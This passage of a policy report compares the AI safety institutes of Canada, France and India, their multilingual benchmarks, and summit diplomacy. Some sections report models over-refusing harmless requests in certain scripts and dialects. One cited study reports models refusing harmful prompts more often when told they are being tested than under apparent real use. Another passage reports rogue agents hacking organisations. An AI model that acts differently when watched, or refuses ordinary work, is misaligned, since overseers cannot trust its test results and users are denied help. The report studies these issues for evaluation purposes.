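*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), the largest recent study of safety in Indian languages, also relied on an automatic judge. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and had native speakers translate them into 12 South Asian languages. They gave the prompts to ten models and used GPT-4o to label the 60,000 answers. GPT-4o labelled 50.5 percent of them safe, 18.7 percent unsafe, 18.4 percent refusals and 12.4 percent ambiguous.

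A quarter of the prompts were harmless, so it is useful to separate refusals from unsafe answers. Some models refused harmless questions too often in certain scripts, which denied users help without making anyone safer. Results also differed greatly between models. Qwen gave unsafe answers 49.5 percent of the time, while Grok-3 gave safe answers 84 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet refused 27 percent of prompts.

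In the study, a model's answers to a prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8 percent of the time. This figure probably exaggerates how much safety differs between languages. Even if a model gave 12 equally safe answers, a judge that was right nine times out of ten would label all of them correctly only 28 percent of the time. A refusal in Odia and a harmless answer in Hindi also count as a disagreement, although neither is dangerous.

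Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked GPT-4o's judgements by having bilingual reviewers label 3,000 answers. The reviewers' agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with one another was 0.67, so people found many of these cases difficult too.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examines refusal more directly, using harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. It also compares how models behave when the prompt suggests real use and when it states that they are being tested. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused in three of the languages, first for suggested real use and then for an announced test.

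| Model | English | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9 → 87.9 | 74.9 → 87.9 | 91.5 → 94.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 → 91.5 | 64.8 → 88.4 | 66.8 → 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 → 84.4 | 59.8 → 78.4 | 64.3 → 84.9 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 → 89.4 | 80.4 → 88.4 | 76.9 → 87.9 |

The two Qwen models, which are Chinese, refused much less often in Tamil and Telugu than in English. Google's Gemma refused more often in Telugu than in English, by almost 20 percentage points. Sarvam-M, from an Indian company, was the most consistent across languages. English tests are therefore a poor guide to refusals in these languages, since they can overstate or understate them.

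The second figure in each pair matters even more for testers. Under real-use conditions, Qwen3's refusal rate was 16 points lower in Tamil than in English. When the test was obvious, the gap was only 3 points. An institute that tested Qwen3 in Tamil but made the test obvious would have missed most of the gap.

### India's benchmarks and the October complaint

In July 2026, India's IT ministry published *Inspect India Evals*, a set of six benchmarks that it built on free testing software from the British institute and tried on five open models. One benchmark tests for stereotyping. It gives the model a short story and asks a question the story doesn't answer, such as which of two job applicants was lazy. If the model picks the applicant from a lower caste instead of replying that it cannot tell, it has relied on a stereotype. The ministry adapted this benchmark from an American test that does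 not cover caste.

Another benchmark covers Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and UPI, its main payment network. A model loses marks for helping a fraudster or for refusing to explain how to enrol. Scores ranged from 20 to 100 percent. A test written for American users would probably miss both faults, which could affect a very large number of people.

The ministry's refusal test is less convincing. The ministry warns that refusals can fail in Indian languages, but when it gave the five models 50 harmful prompts in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, every model refused every time. One of the five, Sarvam-M, refused only about 77 to 82 percent of harmful prompts under real-use conditions in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. The ministry's prompts may have been too easy or its scoring too generous. The ministry scored the clear cases by keyword and used a small model,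 Llama 3.1 8B, to judge the rest.

Mayank Vatsa complained in October that India lacked AI safety benchmarks, which was no longer strictly true. He also told Business Standard that models were not using benchmarks developed independently in India. That complaint was better supported, since the ministry's knowledge and bias tests are adapted from American ones and only five fairly small models had been tested on the full set. Building on British software is still sensible because it lets other institutes repeat the tests.

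The ministry published the benchmarks under its own name, not the Indian institute's. None of the IndiaAI Mission's thirteen projects aims to measure refusal in Indian languages. Such a project would fit the government's argument from diversity and would also be frontier work.

### Nigerian Pidgin, Quebec and Cree

Canada's main grant for language research addresses safeguards that are too strict, rather than dangers that tests miss. It funds a network on dialect bias that works with speakers of Nigerian Pidgin. AI systems may misread these speakers' ordinary speech as toxic, inappropriate or harmful, according to CIFAR's *Mitigating Dialect Bias*. Users can then have harmless requests refused or harmless posts removed. The team plans to develop benchmarks, technical fixes and policy proposals with Pidgin-speaking communities.

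This research is about unfair answers, and calling it frontier safety would be a stretch. But it does protect against a bad remedy for weak refusals in Telugu. A developer that responded by making its filters stricter in every language could leave Pidgin speakers worse off. Brooks reported that Canada's International Development Research Centre is helping to fund the network. This may explain why a Canadian safety programme chose a West African language.

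In the joint exercises, Canada left French to France, although French is one of Canada's official languages. The French team treated it as a single language. The team noted that French has official status in 27 countries, but did not compare the French of Paris with that of Quebec or Dakar. Neither exercise on safeguards included an Indigenous language of Canada, such as Cree or Inuktitut. Canada's choice of languages has some logic, as Cantonese is among the ten languages Canadians most often speak at home.

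### What a weapons test in Telugu would need

The comparisons of safeguards across languages covered crime, privacy, prejudice and fraud, but none measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It is reasonable to infer from the weaker refusals in those areas that language also affects the worst frontier risks, but nobody has yet tested this properly.

AI companies take seriously the possibility that English tests miss dangers. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that public tests of advanced cyber and weapons skills are mostly in English, although not all attackers work in English. Some technical knowledge is also easier to find in other languages, so an English test may understate what a model can do.

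The Forum wants testers to measure how much more a person can do with a model than with a search engine in the same language. They should also test the model separately from the filters around it, because it is unclear which fails outside English. A developer would need to retrain the model if it is at fault, but could otherwise fix the filters.

A test in a local language needs people who know both the language and the science, and few know both Telugu and virology, for example. Every translator who sees a dangerous question could also leak it. The Forum considers national institutes well placed to find these experts and give them a secure place to work. American export rules may restrict who can see the questions, so an Indian team might have to write its own.

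## Whether summits or domestic politics set the scope

All three governments announced their institutes before the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Canada's announcement came 90 days before the summit opened, India's 11 days before and France's 10. Agreements that leaders reached in Paris therefore cannot explain the founding mandates, but preparation for the summit might explain part of them, because the French and Indian announcements came so close to its opening.

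### Getting ready for Paris

France had plenty of time to prepare for the summit, which already had dates when Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron met in Ottawa on 26 September 2024. They promised to coordinate their work on AI because Canada would chair the G7 in the same year as the summit (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024).

INESIA's members treated the summit as a deadline. PEReN began its work on AI-generated images with the Paris summit in mind, and ANSSI presented its guide to cyber risks there. ANSSI also ran a crisis exercise for the summit with more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities. Some 70 companies worked through two scenarios in which attackers had compromised the AI supply chain, the outside models, data and software that a developer builds on, according to ANSSI (2025). LNE's page about INESIA is dated 10 February, the day the summit opened.

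The government probably wanted an institute to show its summit guests, but this is much weaker evidence about the institute's scope. Inria and LNE had agreed in May 2024 to work together on evaluation, mainly with the AI Act in mind. Their plan also mentioned France's international initiatives, so the summit may have been a small part of it from the start.

French domestic politics could also have shaped the summit, since the French Parliament's scientific office had wanted to use it to move discussion beyond risk alone. The summit and the institute may both reflect a preference that French politicians already had.

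India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit with Macron, and *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) described France and India as co-hosts. The Indian launch looks hurried because officials announced the institute before they had set it up, as one would expect if only the announcement had a deadline.

On the other hand, the ministry had been consulting on the institute since the previous October, and the institute may have been just one item in the domestic package that Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that day. The summit can explain at most the date of the announcement, because the emphasis on Indian conditions dates from the discussions of late 2024.

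Canada's institute owes more to a summit than the other two do, but that summit was Bletchley, where François-Philippe Champagne first raised the idea. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, Champagne and Michelle Donelan, then the British technology minister, presented cooperation between their institutes as building on the Bletchley Declaration. The institute's funding came from the April 2024 budget, ten months before the Paris summit, as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Bletchley did not fully determine the institute's scope, since the summit was mainly about the most capable models, while Canada's mandate also covers fraud and impersonation.

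### From safety to action

The emphasis changed in Paris, starting with the name: France held an AI Action Summit, whereas the British had called theirs an AI Safety Summit. In the summit statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, participants from more than 100 countries set priorities that included the public interest, narrower digital divides and faster progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. France also announced commitments to invest more than 109 billion euros in the following years, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from CSIS, an American think tank.

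According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) quotes the signatories as wanting AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Safety comes fifth in that list, and an institute could not have worked out from the list what to test.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration, for almost opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Americans also reportedly disliked the declaration's references to diversity and its emphasis on multilateral governance. The British thought it was too vague about global governance and said too little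 about national security.

*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reported that political momentum waned in the main hall while side events showed real progress in research on managing AI risk. It also suggested that the British refusal might signal that London would defend the legacy of Bletchley. The Canadian institute contributed to the technical work at the summit by publishing, jointly with others, results from model tests and an inventory of tools for assessing risk.

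The Canadian government also noticed the change. In its 2025 briefing note for the minister, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote that Paris had "placed greater emphasis on supporting adoption and innovation", and added that Canada and its closest allies still recognized the importance of building trust in AI. This politely distanced Canada from the host, but only slightly, because the department ended the note by calling trust essential for adoption and innovation.

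### New Delhi and the AI divide

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It addressed risks but also highlighted the opportunities of AI and built on the Paris summit, according to Paris Guardian's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026). India and France affirmed two principles, to bridge the global AI divide and to "democratize" AI resources through openness. In practice, the second means giving more countries and people access to models, data and computing.

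These were already India's priorities at home, where the IndiaAI Mission had reserved most of its budget for computing and Indian-built models. India therefore seems to have brought its domestic programme to the summit it hosted, much as France had in 2025.

The summit mostly gave safety institutes a place to meet. According to AISI, the Network's members planned to use the meeting to compare what they had learned, test their methods on real-world uses and agree on priorities for the next phase. The subject of real-world uses suited India, where supporters of a local approach had been asking for tests in clinics, banks and public services. The meeting was also an obvious chance for India to join the Network, but India had not joined by the members' next meeting in July.

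### Three tests of influence

If either summit changed what an institute does, the government should then have reworded the institute's mandate, provided new funding or chosen different projects. The table gives the main evidence for each country.

| Country | Wording | Money | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Mandate unchanged in July 2026; officials revised the briefing note in 2025 | C$50 million more in June 2026 | First grants in June 2025, seven of ten on dangerous or hard-to-oversee systems |
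| France | Reliability and security both still in the research programme of September 2026 | 13.5 million euros for that programme | Cyber guide, crisis exercise and image detection for the Paris summit |
| India | Fuller mandate in May 2025, with the same focus on Indian conditions | Same 20.46 crore rupees in March 2026 | Three deepfake projects in October 2025; six benchmarks in July 2026 |

Canada changed some of its wording after the Paris summit, but not to match the summit's agenda. The revised briefing note put more stress on security, and most of the first grants went to work on keeping AI under control. In July 2025 the institute also joined a British-led alignment fund, which tied it more closely to one of the two governments that had refused to sign the Paris declaration. The extra C$50 million came four months after the New Delhi summit, but the summit is an unlikely cause because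 the money was part of a national strategy on which Evan Solomon had held a public consultation the previous autumn.

Mark Carney's government put more weight on AI adoption after it took office. An election and worries about the economy explain this more simply than the Paris summit does, though the summit's agenda was similar. Canada's shift and the Paris agenda may also both reflect a wider trend, as several governments were losing interest in AI rules in early 2025.

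The summit's clearest effect on French projects came before it opened, and there is little evidence of an effect afterwards. The money for INESIA's research arrived 19 months after the summit and paid for a programme that two of INESIA's members had announced in 2024. The investment commitments that France announced around the summit were about 8,000 times as large as that funding. If the summit had made evaluation a French priority, the funding would probably have been larger and come sooner.

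India passes almost none of the tests. Its safety budget did not grow after either summit, and the ministry had invited the second round of projects two months before the Paris summit. The most likely summit effect is *Inspect India Evals*, a set of benchmarks the ministry published five months after the New Delhi summit. The ministry may have decided to use the British institute's free testing software after talking there with the institute, which coordinates the Network, but it could have downloaded the software at any time.

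These tests can easily miss the effects of preparing for a summit, which seem to have been larger than the effects of the meetings themselves. They also cannot show whether a summit stopped a change that would otherwise have happened. If the Paris summit had required testing for biological weapons, France might have had to find an expert body to add to INESIA. The summit set few priorities among the dangers, so each government was free to carry on as before.

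Domestic causes explain more of the three mandates than the summits do: concern about public trust in Canada, the AI Act in France, and local conditions and a reluctance to regulate in India. The summits gave officials deadlines, contacts and reasons to announce something.

### The Network drops "safety"

In December 2025, between the two summits, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

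The British government presented the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called trust "a necessity" and said the Network's mission was to make it the foundation of progress. Canadian and French ministers had made a similar argument for their own institutes.

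American politics is a more likely reason for the new name. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the American centre hosted the San Diego meeting where members confirmed the change. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had told the centre to work on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A network about measurement is easier for such a government to support than one about safety. No member has confirmed this explanation, and the new name also describes the work fairly well, since the Network had been running joint tests from the start.

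The Network published its first statement under the new name on 13 February 2026, four days before Macron arrived in India for the summit. Its members agreed on eight points and left five questions open. Most of the points concern good method, such as reporting each evaluation separately and writing the main findings so that a policymaker can follow them.

In one of the eight points, which bears directly on India's argument, members agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. Canada's tests in Telugu had helped supply the evidence for this. India was not in the Network, so it could not make the case there itself.

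Disagreements about scope reappear in the questions members left open. They could not settle whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to harm in the real world. Using a risk model requires a tester to name the harm, such as a stolen pension or a released virus. Without one, the tester can measure a model's score in chemistry and leave others to argue about what it means. Members also left open how flexible reporting templates should be.

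Three members then took one open question each. According to AISI, Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, the Canadian institute about what to disclose, and INESIA about priorities when resources are short. That last question is relevant to INESIA because it borrows all its staff. The members next plan to agree on methods for testing AI agents. So far they have standardized how to test more than what to test for, and each institute can follow the guidance without changing its mandate. The July 2026 guidance omits refusal tests, which is consistent with the new name.

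### From "certain risks" to a proposed safety board

In May 2026 France hosted the G7's digital ministers in Paris, and safety was still a modest part of the agenda. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the ministers acknowledged "certain risks" from AI, including malicious misuse. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*, a summary from a civil society project, reports that they also supported the detection of synthetic content and wider use of AI by small businesses. The agenda remained quite close to the programme of February 2025, with more attention to children.

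After the summer's incidents, Canada asked for much more. BNN Bloomberg reported that Solomon discussed his proposed "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, having raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China and India, so the G20 conversation may matter more if the aim is a board with wide membership.

Solomon gave few details about the board. It would need testers, access to unreleased models and a way to respond to bad results, and Canada's institute is short of at least the first two. Building it through the G7 would also be awkward because the United States takes over the presidency in 2027. French minister Anne Le Hénanff conceded in May that it would be "highly ambitious" to expect very precise action from Washington even on AI's energy use.

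### A second Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 Macron held another meeting on AI, this time about safety. Around 50 leaders, company heads and researchers took part by video on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. The Élysée published the outcome that evening in the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories promised that governments, researchers and developers would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They gave the Network a role in making methods and results easier to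 compare.

Governments recognized that laws should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about. They also promised to build in ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use, which would cover incidents like the one during OpenAI's training run.

The signatories promised to share information about serious incidents, and governments agreed to give whistleblowers safe and confidential channels. They were more cautious than Solomon had been about a new organization, agreeing only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents "would help, and what its scope could be".

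The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, including Canada and France, and ten companies as the first signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows that Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next morning, but it omits Sakana AI, one of the original ten companies. India was on neither list, though the declaration remained open to new signatories.

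| Government | Statement of February 2025 | Declaration of November 2026, as of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| France | Signed | Signed |
| India | Signed | Not listed |
| China | Signed | Not listed |
| United Kingdom | Refused | Signed |
| United States | Refused | Not listed, although the treasury secretary took part |

Britain's change of position shows most clearly that the subject of the Paris meetings had moved back towards frontier risk. Britain refused to sign the first statement partly because the text did not deal properly with national security, but it signed a second one that covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

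Macron still held to his earlier agenda, however. The signatories said they aimed to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and they wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Macron had defended open models alongside Modi in June. The day after the safety meeting, he attended a summit on childhood, where participants promised that AI tools meant for children would be tested first, according to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). France had added frontier risk to a broad programme, and INESIA's official missions already allowed for it.

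Events explain this return better than summits or domestic politics. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, linked the declaration to rogue AI agents that had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. Solomon, Vaishnaw and Macron all gave more attention to advanced models within about two months, although their domestic policies are very different.

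The declaration may help the institutes most through its effect on companies. Cohere and Mistral AI both signed it, promising to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Canadian institute could cite this promise when it asks Cohere for access, and INESIA could do the same with Mistral.

But "where appropriate" lets a reluctant company opt out easily, and the signatories set no shared limits on acceptable risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak. Google and Meta did not sign, and the declaration has no budget.

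According to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026), India joined the United States and other partners in a different agreement that month. The declaration is about securing the critical minerals, chip design and energy networks that AI depends on. India could still sign the Paris text, but its choice fits its spending under the IndiaAI Mission, where far more money has gone to computing than to safety.
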